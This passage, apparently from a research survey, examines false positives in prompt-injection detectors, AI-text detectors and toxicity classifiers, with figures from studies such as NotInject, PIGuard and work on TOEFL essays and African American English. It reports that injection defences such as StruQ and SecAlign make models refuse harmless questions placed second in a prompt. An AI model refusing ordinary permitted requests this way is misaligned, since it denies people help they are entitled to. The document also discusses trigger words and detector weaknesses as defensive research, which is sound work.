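ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged slightly under half of the NotInject sentences, little better than chance, while PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flagged nearly all of them. Trigger words can't be the whole explanation for these last three, since they also flagged around two thirds or more of ordinary requests. ProtectAIv2 shows the effect of the NotInject sentences more clearly, because its false-positive rate was three times as high on them as on ordinary requests. LlamaGuard3 almost never raised a false flag, but it missed nearly three quarters of the attacks.

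### Retraining a detector to ignore trigger words

Li and Liu also developed a way to reduce these false flags. They first called the resulting detector InjecGuard, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, published it under its current name. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, here on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks.
2. Give the classifier every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word that it flags reveals a bias.
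3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain random combinations of one, two or three of these words.
4. Have a language model check that the sentences really are harmless.
5. Add them to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

The second step saves developers work because they don't need to guess in advance which words will cause trouble. But the procedure finds only biases that a single word can reveal, so it could miss a classifier's reaction to a commanding tone across a whole paragraph.

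| Training | False flags on NotInject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With extra attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and tables | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| With the extra attacks and the new harmless sentences | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Adding the extra attacks alone improved detection but also made the classifier flag more harmless sentences. Adding the new harmless sentences reversed this side effect and slightly raised the detection rate. Retraining from scratch was essential, because when Li and Liu only continued training the existing classifier, it still flagged 31.9% of the NotInject sentences. An earlier general method for removing shortcuts reduced false flags to 13.3%, but the detection rate fell to 65.5%.

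The improvement probably overstates what other writers would gain. The same language model wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same instructions, so the classifier was trained on material much like the test. On ordinary requests from other sources, false flags fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%. Li and Liu caution that NotInject may not represent specialised fields such as healthcare or finance, and the same caution applies to law and religion.

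### Words, position and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether defences react to trigger words and other surface features. They used only harmless prompts to test external filters, such as the detectors above, and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that retrain the AI model itself to resist attacks.

The reported rise in false refusals of up to 50% from a single trigger word comes from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each. The largest increase was for LakeraGuard, an external filter, which rejected 9.1% of ordinary requests and 58.5% of these sentences. The retrained AI models rejected at most 15.9% of them, and one model rejected none. The comparison also uses two different sets of prompts, so the trigger words are not the only difference between them.

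A second test avoids this problem by removing the trigger words from the same sentences.

| Filter | Rejected with trigger words | Rejected without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words explain most of the false flags from ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2, but far fewer of those from the other detectors. LakeraGuard still rejected nearly half of the sentences without the trigger words, and Deepset's rejection rate barely changed. Something else about these sentences, perhaps their subject or phrasing, must account for the remaining rejections. PromptGuard2 is a newer version of PromptGuard, which flagged 99.1% of the full NotInject set, so developers can apparently reduce this kind of error a great deal between versions.

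A question's position in the prompt affected the retrained AI models more than trigger words did. The researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused to answer each. With the StruQ defence, the AI model Llama 3 refused 6% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral, another AI model, refused 1.1% in first position and 89.6% in second with the SecAlign defence. Other combinations gave smaller increases, and on a set of 30 mathematics problems, Llama 3 with StruQ refused none in first position and 13.3% in second.

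This probably happens because attackers often add their instructions after the legitimate ones, so a model trained on such examples learns to treat whatever comes last as suspicious. Someone who pastes a long document and asks a question at the end might have the same problem, but the experiment tested only pairs of questions.

The researchers also describe a bias against topics missing from the defence's training data, citing the retrained AI models' lower scores on science and mathematics questions. However, nearly all of these scores match the averages from the two-question prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from that of a late position.

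### "Shall", "must" and commandments

No study cited here tested a prompt-injection detector on statutes, contracts or scripture, so the following argument about their risk of being flagged is an inference from the tests above.

Legal writing uses some of the same words as attacks, and for the same purpose, to set one instruction above another. A judge may tell a jury to disregard a witness's answer, and a contract may override earlier terms. "Disregard" and "instructions" were among the most heavily weighted words in Shire and Kim's simple detector, so a guide to jury instructions could score highly on it. The first of the Ten Commandments, "Thou shalt have no other gods before me", addresses its readers directly and forbids them to obey a rival authority. Attacks on AI models often do the same, so a detector that had learned this pattern could flag both.

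A command alone is probably a weaker cue than these words. People often give AI models orders ("Write a poem", "Summarise this report"), and the harmless examples that Li and Liu used for training include a large collection of them. A classifier that treated every command as an attack would therefore do badly on its training data. "Must" and "shall" might also be too common in harmless text to be strong cues on their own.

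The risk is likely to be higher when a detector screens documents instead of users' requests. An email or contract that an AI model is asked to summarise should contain no orders for that model, so a developer might reasonably treat any order in it as suspicious. The detector then has to recognise who the order is for. "The tenant must vacate the property" is an instruction to a tenant, and a model summarising the contract has no reason to act on it.

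Two results suggest that detectors have trouble telling harmless documents from attacks when the two are written or formatted alike. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged nearly all harmless notices that had the same formatting as attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, two public detectors flagged all the software documentation. Its many instructions to human readers may have triggered them, although one of the detectors also flagged a remark about the weather.

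AI-text detectors can mistake legal and scriptural prose for machine writing because it is so predictable. That error is not evidence that a prompt-injection detector would flag the commands in such prose.

### Evidence that genre matters more than style

If emotional wording causes false flags, rewriting a text in a plainer style should remove them. Lai tested this on celebrity news by having four language models judge whether articles were real or fake. The results therefore concern credibility, not manipulation, but no other study discussed in this section reports false-positive rates by genre.

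Lai took 1,421 real entertainment articles and 379 real hard-news articles from the same collection and gave the models only the text.

| Model | Real entertainment news judged fake | Real hard news judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, made few errors and showed no meaningful difference between the genres, so a language model can judge entertainment news without this penalty.

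Lai defined entertainment news by both its subject (celebrities and private life) and its emotional or narrative style, so either could explain the difference between genres. To separate the two, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news while keeping their content. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 10% of the articles fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the errors.

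The experiment is too small to rule out an effect of style. GPT-5.2's increase in false flags comes from nine articles, of which seven became false flags after rewriting and two stopped being so. If the rewriting had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. The models' verdicts also vary between runs. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same prompt on the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly judged fake, its verdict changed on 94 of them. Some of the changes after rewriting could therefore have happened without it.

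The rewriting may also have introduced a new cue. Lai cites Su and colleagues, who found that fake-news detectors wrongly flag real news after a language model has paraphrased it. GPT-5.2 may have penalized the machine-written prose as much as the gossip. The signs of machine writing could then have offset the benefit of the plainer wording, leaving little visible change overall.

Other evidence does point towards genre. Lai examined the models' explanations for 85 false flags. In 29 cases, the stated reason was that nobody could verify a claim about someone's private life, in 21 it was that entertainment journalism in general is untrustworthy, and in 6 it was both. The remaining 29 fitted neither pattern. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but these objections would apply equally if the article were rewritten in another style. A sermon in any style could draw a similar objection,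 since nobody can verify a claim about the afterlife from the text.

Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker who specialises in entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 false flags. The share of fake articles it caught did not fall (51.3% before and 53.9% after). The articles stayed the same, so the change must have come from how the model approached the genre. The instruction did not help GPT-5.2 in a smaller trial, where it corrected 3 of 33 false flags and created 7 new ones.

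### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare versions of the same text that differ only in emphasis. Researchers could collect sermons, statutes, campaign speeches and charity appeals, and have human editors write a plain version of each. A plain sermon would keep its claims and its request to the congregation but drop the repetition, exclamations and vivid descriptions. In a statute, the editors might replace "must" with "is required to", which leaves the duty unchanged.

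The experiment would also need a control version in which the editors change about as many words without touching the emphasis. Otherwise, the detector's verdict might change because of editing in general. Li and colleagues describe a similar control for trigger words, which inserts a random technical term of about the same length. Because of the inconsistency Lai found, each detector should judge every version several times, at a threshold fixed in advance.

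Only texts whose verdict changes provide evidence about the effect of emphasis, so the sample must be large. Suppose plain wording removes the flag from 5% of texts and adds one to 1%. Among 400 texts, 20 would lose the flag and 4 would gain one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Among 50 texts, as in Lai's experiment, only about three verdicts would change, too few to support any conclusion.

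If emphasis is the cause, detectors should flag the plain sermon less than the original, and an emphatic version of an ordinary weather report more than the plain report. If genre or topic is the cause, they should flag both versions of the sermon about equally. Both could be true, and the answer could differ between detectors, as it did between the language models in Lai's study.

Researchers would also need manipulative texts in both emphatic and plain styles, such as two versions of a sermon in which the preacher invents a dying child to raise money for a private debt. A detector is measuring emphasis if it flags only the emphatic version and flags an honest emphatic sermon just as readily. If it flags both versions but not the honest sermon, it is detecting something closer to manipulation.

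## Non-native, formal, legal and scriptural prose in AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors put a different set of writers at risk. Many of these detectors react to predictable prose, so they can wrongly flag people who use a small vocabulary, follow the conventions of a genre or quote well-known texts. A student who is wrongly flagged may be accused of cheating rather than manipulation.

### The 2023 study of non-native essays

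Concern about non-native writers dates largely from a March 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.AI, on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum. The essays were responses to the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of these essays, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

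All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. If the detectors' errors had been unrelated, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most, so they were probably reacting to something the 18 essays had in common. These essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the narrower range of words and constructions people use in a second language.

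To test this explanation, they had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays.

| Essays | Instruction to ChatGPT | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Make the word choices sound more native | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American eighth-graders | Simplify the word choices, as if by a non-native speaker | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second, as the explanation predicts. In the first case, the detectors flagged far fewer of the reworded essays than of the human originals, even though the reworded essays were partly machine-written. The second result is less clear because ChatGPT's involvement, rather than the simpler words, may have caused some of the new flags.

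The rewording experiments are better evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders differ in age, task and topic as well as language background. Both samples are also small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Liang and colleagues found a similar difference in perplexity among experienced writers. In 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others (p = 0.035). But they did not report how many of these abstracts the detectors would flag.

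### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with an edited version of itself instead of comparing different groups of people, so the author and content stayed the same and only the language changed. They used 135,389 pairs of documents from 2018 to 2025, mostly academic papers and application essays. Non-native speakers wrote the originals and native-speaking editors revised them. The editing company, Wordvice, supplied the documents and employs one of the three researchers. It forbids its editors to rewrite with AI but lets them use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as a wrong verb ending.

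The researchers ran 13 free detectors on both versions. The table gives results for some of these detectors on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022. Nearly all of these pairs predate ChatGPT, so the researchers count every flag as false.

| Detector | What it relies on | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of each word | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Training on labelled examples | 92.7% | 94.4% |
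| RADAR | Training on labelled examples | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of language-model probabilities | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | Training on labelled examples | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | Changes in predictability across a text | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Some of these detectors would therefore almost certainly flag a non-native researcher's writing, while others almost certainly would not. The same editing also reduced MAGE's false flags by 13 percentage points but increased Fast-DetectGPT's by about 5. Heavier editing usually produced larger shifts in the same direction. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 among the least edited fifth of documents and 0.21 among the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

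The false-positive rates themselves depend heavily on one decision. The detectors produce different kinds of numbers, so Park and colleagues converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged every text that scored above 0.5. For a detector called Log-likelihood, the conversion is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(L + 5))),

where L is the average logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each word. The score reaches 0.5 when L is −5, which corresponds to a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. The originals had an average score of 0.98, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 21, so nearly all of them were far past the cut-off. This detector's false-positive rate of 99.6% therefore mainly shows that the cut-off was unsuitable for academic prose.

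The very low rates are also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues included no machine-written texts, so Binoculars might have raised few false flags only because it flagged almost nothing at that threshold. Their paper also gives two sets of rates for the years before ChatGPT, with RADAR at 75.8% in one and 88.3% in the other. The average changes in score after editing are more reliable because they do not depend on the threshold.

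### Why polishing can help or hurt

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, making non-native essays sound more native made detectors less likely to flag them as AI-written. But when Smirnov tested detectors trained on labelled examples, correcting the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21.

In a third study, AI polishing made letters more likely to be flagged as AI-generated. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, explain that they and their colleagues collected letters to a dermatology journal from authors in the United States and three Asian countries, then had an AI model make them more readable. Detectors marked 75–85% of the polished letters as AI-generated, regardless of the authors' language background. Before polishing, the detectors had classified 97–100% of the letters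 as human, according to Du and Koga (2025) in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, who also object that working in the United States does not make someone a native speaker of English. The new flags were not entirely false, since AI had edited the letters.

The type of detector may explain some of the disagreement. Rarer words make a perplexity detector less likely to flag a text, but Smirnov's detectors use their own internal measure of typicality. Grammatical mistakes can make a text look less typical, so correcting them may remove signs that a human wrote it.

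But in Park and colleagues' results, detectors of the same type did not always respond to human editing in the same way. Of the three trained on labelled examples, two (MAGE and RADAR) gave lower scores after editing and one (RoBERTa) gave higher scores. The detectors that measure predictability most directly also gave higher scores, whereas Liang and colleagues' results might suggest that more native-sounding English would lower them.

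The kind of polishing probably matters too. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enhance the vocabulary, which might turn "a big problem" into "a formidable obstacle" and raise the text's perplexity score by making it less predictable. A human editor often replaces an unusual phrase with the expected one, such as changing "we made the experiment" to "we performed the experiment", which would lower the score.

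AI editing may also leave its own traces that a trained detector can detect, which could explain what happened to the dermatology letters. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against one another. A student who has an essay proofread can't know whether this makes a flag more or less likely without knowing which detector the school uses.

### Later tests on English learners

Most of the later evidence on English learners comes from organisations with a commercial or institutional interest in detection:

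- Stowe (2026), in *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, works for Pindrop, which sells detection software.
- Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers an AI-text detector.
- Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, works for ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Hao has also applied for a patent on a detection method.
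- Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, published its own figures, and Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, summarises them.

| Source | Detectors and texts | Result for English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Stowe | 16 public detectors, about 41,700 student essays | Most detectors flagged learners more often, usually by a small margin |
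| Basu and colleagues | Four free detectors, about 8,000 student essays | Desklib flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of others; Radar flagged 37% and 35% |
| Hao, citing Jiang and colleagues | Detectors developed for a large writing test | Carefully developed detectors need not be biased |
| Turnitin, cited by Ardito | Turnitin's own detector, larger collections of longer texts | No bias |

Basu and colleagues report "recall" on human-written text, the share of human texts that a detector correctly recognises as human. Low recall here means many false flags, whereas in most studies of detectors it means that machine text goes undetected. Desklib's recall of 0.77 on learners' essays means that it wrongly flagged 23% of them. The other two detectors, E5 and ZipPy, flagged roughly three quarters or more of all the essays. Which group fared worse with these two is unclear, because the paper's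 figures for human texts and for machine texts imply opposite answers.

The results in the table are compatible if bias depends on how developers build a detector. A standardised test gives developers unusually good conditions because, as Hao points out, the questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the testing company has many genuine essays. A detector trained on essays from native and non-native candidates can learn to classify both as human-written, whereas a general-purpose detector's training data may include nothing like a particular learner's writing. So the research by Jiang and colleagues, including Hao, suggests that bias is avoidable but does not show that detectors in everyday use avoid it.

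Text length may explain some of the difference between Turnitin's results and those of Liang and colleagues. Turnitin objected that the 91 TOEFL essays were each under 150 words, and short texts give a detector less to analyze. Liang and colleagues also had not tested Turnitin's detector, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Ardito opposes the use of detectors in universities but concluded in 2023 that there was too little evidence to say that they were biased.

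Stowe's method may understate the gap learners experience. It controls for perplexity and text length, so it compares learners with other students whose essays are equally predictable and equally long. If detectors flag learners because their prose is predictable, controlling for perplexity removes much of the gap. Basu and colleagues' figures include the effect of predictability, but also any effect of differences in length or topic.

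Detectors may not affect all learners equally. Stowe found that seven detectors disproportionately flagged essays by non-White learners and only one disproportionately flagged essays by White learners, with a stronger effect among men. These counts may exaggerate the difference, because a bias against White learners would have been harder to detect if the collection contained fewer of them. Race and gender on their own had little effect. Most detectors flagged students from better-off families slightly more often than poorer students, which suggests that disadvantage doesn't always raise the risk.

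Stowe also found that more accurate detectors tended to be less biased. This is partly arithmetic, since a detector that makes few errors can't make many more of them on one group than on another. Expert human readers showed no significant bias, but they were right only 45–53% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

### The US Constitution, the Bible and legal formulas

According to Ardito, many news outlets reported in July 2023 that detectors had classified the US Constitution as AI-generated. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) cites several of these reports, including one by Edwards. The reports are good evidence of how some detectors failed, but a single famous document can't provide a false-positive rate for legal writing.

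Both papers point to memorisation as the cause. The Constitution appears many times in language models' training data, usually word for word, so a model can predict almost every word of it. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, compared with roughly 21 for the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. A perplexity detector therefore scores the Constitution as extremely machine-like, although the low perplexity shows only that the model has seen the text before.

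The same reasoning applies to scripture, which people also copy word for word. Similar reports circulate about the Bible, but no study cited here tested a detector on it, so it remains only a likely example.

Nobody is going to accuse the authors of the Constitution of using ChatGPT. The people at risk are those who quote such texts at length, because perplexity is an average over the whole document. Suppose a 500-word theology essay has a perplexity of 20, and the student then replaces 100 of those words with a memorised verse whose perplexity is 1.01. The perplexity of the whole essay becomes

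20^0.8 × 1.01^0.2 ≈ 11.

The quotation nearly halves the perplexity, even though the rest of the student's prose is unchanged. A detector could avoid this by ignoring quotations, if it can find them.

Stock phrases also make legal drafting predictable. "Null and void" and "for the avoidance of doubt" appear in thousands of older contracts, and lawyers deliberately reuse them because courts have already settled what they mean. Religious writing has its own formulas, such as "world without end". A language model can predict such phrases even in a new document that wasn't in its training data.

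Creo and Ranganath report that later work fixed the error with the Constitution, but this may not help lawyers. A developer could correct the error by training a detector to recognise famous documents, which would not change how it classifies a new contract.

Little direct evidence exists about legal writing. In Basu and colleagues' tests, Desklib flagged 11% of blog posts in the category "law", within the range of 10–15% for the nine other categories. This suggests that writing about law is no more likely to be flagged than writing about technology or the arts, but the result may not apply to contracts or statutes, which blog posts rarely resemble.

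### Other formal prose

In Smirnov's study, one detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native speakers, so formality itself might be a risk. But detectors differ widely on news articles, which are also formal. In Basu and colleagues' collection, E5 flagged 92–97% of human-written news, depending on the articles' political leaning, and Desklib flagged 5–11%. Radar flagged only 1%, but it also caught only about 5% of AI-written versions, so it was classifying nearly everything as human. In Park and colleagues' study, Radar flagged about three quarters of human manuscripts. The difference could come from the genre or from how each team set up the detector.

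Informal writing isn't necessarily safer. Desklib flagged 65% of short texts in standard American English, 74% of text messages in Singaporean English and 80% of texts in African American English. The high rate for standard English suggests brevity is a large part of the problem. The texts come from different collections, so the 9- and 15-point gaps between standard American English and the other two could reflect dialect, topic or length.

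In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) measured a trained classifier's errors on several kinds of Russian prose. All the human texts dated from before 2022. Kirichenko trained and tested the classifier on 18 splits of the texts and reported the median false-positive rate for each kind of prose.

| Human-written texts | Median false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 6.6% |
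| Translated prose | 3.4% |
| News | 1.3% |
| All texts | 3.8% |

Academic writers therefore had a higher risk than average, while journalists, whose work had been professionally edited, had the lowest. The journalists' result counts against the idea that all polished prose looks machine-written. Some divisions gave much worse results than the median, and in the least favourable of the 18, the classifier flagged 52% of the academic papers. Every text labelled as formal was an academic paper, so the study can't separate the effect of formal wording from that of other features of academic writing, such as its topics or layout.

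### Instructions and formatting

Kirichenko's main experiment tested whether the instructions behind a text affect how machine-like it looks. People often write to a brief that prescribes structure and style, which might make their work look machine-written. Kirichenko used only machine-written texts to isolate the effect of the instructions. Four generation systems, each using a different family of language models, completed 45 writing tasks under different instructions. These included a neutral specification and an instruction to avoid typical features of machine writing.

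Four scoring methods then compared the results:

| Scoring method | Effect of telling the model to avoid machine-like features |
|---|---|
| Index of stylistic features | Less machine-like, by 1.8 points out of 100 |
| Classifier trained on the same features | Less machine-like, by 9 percentage points |
| Predictability to a language model | Less machine-like |
| Language model acting as a judge | More machine-like, by 0.5 points out of 100 |

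All four changes were statistically significant, although the judge's was very small. When Kirichenko removed formatting features such as headings and lists from the first method's index, the same texts appeared 2.0 points *more* machine-like. The instruction had apparently made the formatting less machine-like but the wording slightly more so, so the overall score depended on how much weight the index gave to each.

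A second experiment made small changes to 60 documents. In one document, Kirichenko removed the symbols that mark bold type and left the words unchanged. The estimated probability that a machine had written the text fell from at least 97% to at most 23% in all six versions of the classifier that Kirichenko could apply to the document. The software that prepares texts for the classifier had been treating bold lines as headings. Without the symbols, it treated them as ordinary prose, which changed what the classifier measured.

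That document was machine-written, so removing the bold type caused a missed detection rather than a false flag. The case was also unusual, since changes to formatting symbols reversed only about 2% of the classifier's decisions across all 60 documents. Still, it shows that a verdict can depend on how software reads a document's layout, which its author has no reason to think about.

Kirichenko also built a classifier whose only input was the website or generator each text came from. It ranked human and machine texts perfectly in the typical test. But at the standard threshold, it typically flagged every human text from a website that was not in its training data. A detector that learns to recognise its sources can therefore score well in tests and still fail on a new group of writers.

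### Native writers in an unfamiliar language

When detectors flag English learners, it is hard to tell whether the cause is limited proficiency or writing unlike the detectors' training data. Tests on Kazakh help separate these explanations. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh encyclopaedia articles, news, web pages and student work, all published before ChatGPT's release. Most of the writers were presumably fluent, but the five public detectors in the table were trained on English.

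| Detector | All human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

HC3 produced no false flags because it flagged nothing, and TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones. Adjusting the thresholds did not make any of the detectors useful. When Ozaman set each detector to flag 1% of a separate sample of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. Desklib had flagged 15% of essays by American students who were not learning English, but it flagged about 80% of the Kazakh student work. The two collections differ in more than language, but limited proficiency is unlikely to explain so many flags.

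Formality does not explain the pattern either. Desklib flagged 48% of encyclopaedia articles but 62% of web pages, which are less formal.

A detector trained on Kazakh did much better. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of human passages. After Ozaman chose a new threshold using other Kazakh human writing, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the detector still caught 98.8% of text from the AI models it had trained on. It caught considerably less text from two models built specifically for Kazakh. It also did worse on short texts, flagging 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words at the original threshold. This was partly because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so the detector had apparently learned to associate short length with machine writing.

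Ozaman, a native speaker, later checked 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 sound. The others were broken, contained boilerplate or read like machine translations. These defects do not seem to explain the false flags, since Fakespot flagged 9 of the 33 sound passages and TMR flagged 28, both close to their overall rates. Only 6 of the 13 student texts in the sample were sound, so the rates for student work are the least certain.

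Ozaman did not test commercial detectors. GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram do not list Kazakh among the languages they support, but a vendor that Kazakh universities use advertises a false-positive rate of 1%. The results may not apply to other languages either. Ozaman cites a Czech study by Al Ali and colleagues that found no systematic bias against non-native speakers.

### Finding out who is most exposed

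The existing figures can't be used to rank these groups by risk, because Desklib's 23% for American English learners and the 6.6% for Russian academic papers come from different detectors, thresholds and kinds of text. To compare the groups fairly, researchers would need to run every detector on texts from all the groups.

A study could separate the effects of language background and genre by recruiting native and non-native speakers with a range of proficiency and having each person write several kinds of text without AI, such as a personal essay, a research summary, a contract clause and a short sermon. If non-native speakers were flagged more often in every genre, language background would be the likely cause. Genre would be the likely cause if everyone was flagged more often when drafting contracts.

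Testing further versions of the same texts could resolve the disagreements about polishing and quotation. A human editor and an AI model could each produce two versions of every text, one with corrected grammar and one with richer vocabulary. Comparing the results would show whether the editor or the kind of edit matters more. Testing the sermons and legal texts with and without long quotations could separate the effect of memorised passages from that of formulaic wording.

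The researchers should set each threshold on separate human texts and include machine-written texts in every genre. Otherwise, a detector could appear fair by flagging nothing, as HC3 did with Kazakh. They should also include commercial detectors, since schools use them and the detector that met Jabarian and Imas's strict cap was commercial. Ideally, nobody who sells detection or editing would run the study.

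Smaller differences in false-positive rates take more texts to detect. About 140 texts per group would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%, while distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 per group. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Stowe's results for non-White learners suggest that researchers would also need samples this large for each combination of language background, race and gender, because an average over all learners could hide which people are most likely to be falsely flagged.

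## Dialect, reclaimed words and activist speech in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers can flag a harmless comment for three reasons. The writer may use a dialect whose everyday words are common in comments labelled offensive. The comment may name a group that abusers also name, such as gay people. Or the people who labelled the training data may have misjudged similar comments because of what they believed or didn't know. These causes overlap because a classifier learns to associate a dialect with offensiveness from people's labels.

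### Names of groups

Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API, found that its early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together, these figures give the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

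P(toxic | "gay") = (0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

Such a comment was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average one, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Other group names were less closely linked to toxicity. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, but "black" was only slightly more common and "feminist" was no more common.

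Later classifiers made similar mistakes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on comments Jigsaw released. It gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim 0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second. These examples don't show how often the error occurs.

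### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and other people do too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how Perspective scored it at the time. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing and speakers of the dialect do not find the second offensive.

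To find the cause, they examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using software trained on 60 million tweets with known locations (*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021). In both collections, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.355).

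Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. "White-aligned" here means English typical of mostly white areas.

| Collection | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Tweets wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | Tweets wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | Abusive, hateful or spam tweets classed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

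The classifiers were too strict with African American English and too lenient with white-aligned English. This didn't show in overall accuracy, which on the smaller collection was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, yet its total error on that dialect was only 5.7%. At most about 12% of the test tweets in that dialect can therefore have been labelled inoffensive, and annotators had labelled the rest offensive. If some of those offensive labels were wrong, the classifier was marked correct for repeating the mistake, and its true false-positive rate was probably higher than 46.3%.

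The many offensive labels are partly due to how researchers gathered the tweets. They searched for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech vocabulary. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), some of these terms are common in African American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in the dialect.

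Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on this collection and four others, then ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The last two columns of the table compare only tweets that contain the same word, either the form of the n-word that ends in "-a" (which African Americans often use without hostility) or "bitch".

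| Label (size of training collection) | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio | Ratio with the "-a" word | Ratio with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (16,849) | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Sexism (6,909) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Offensive (24,783) | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Harassment (20,360) | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Abusive (91,951) | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

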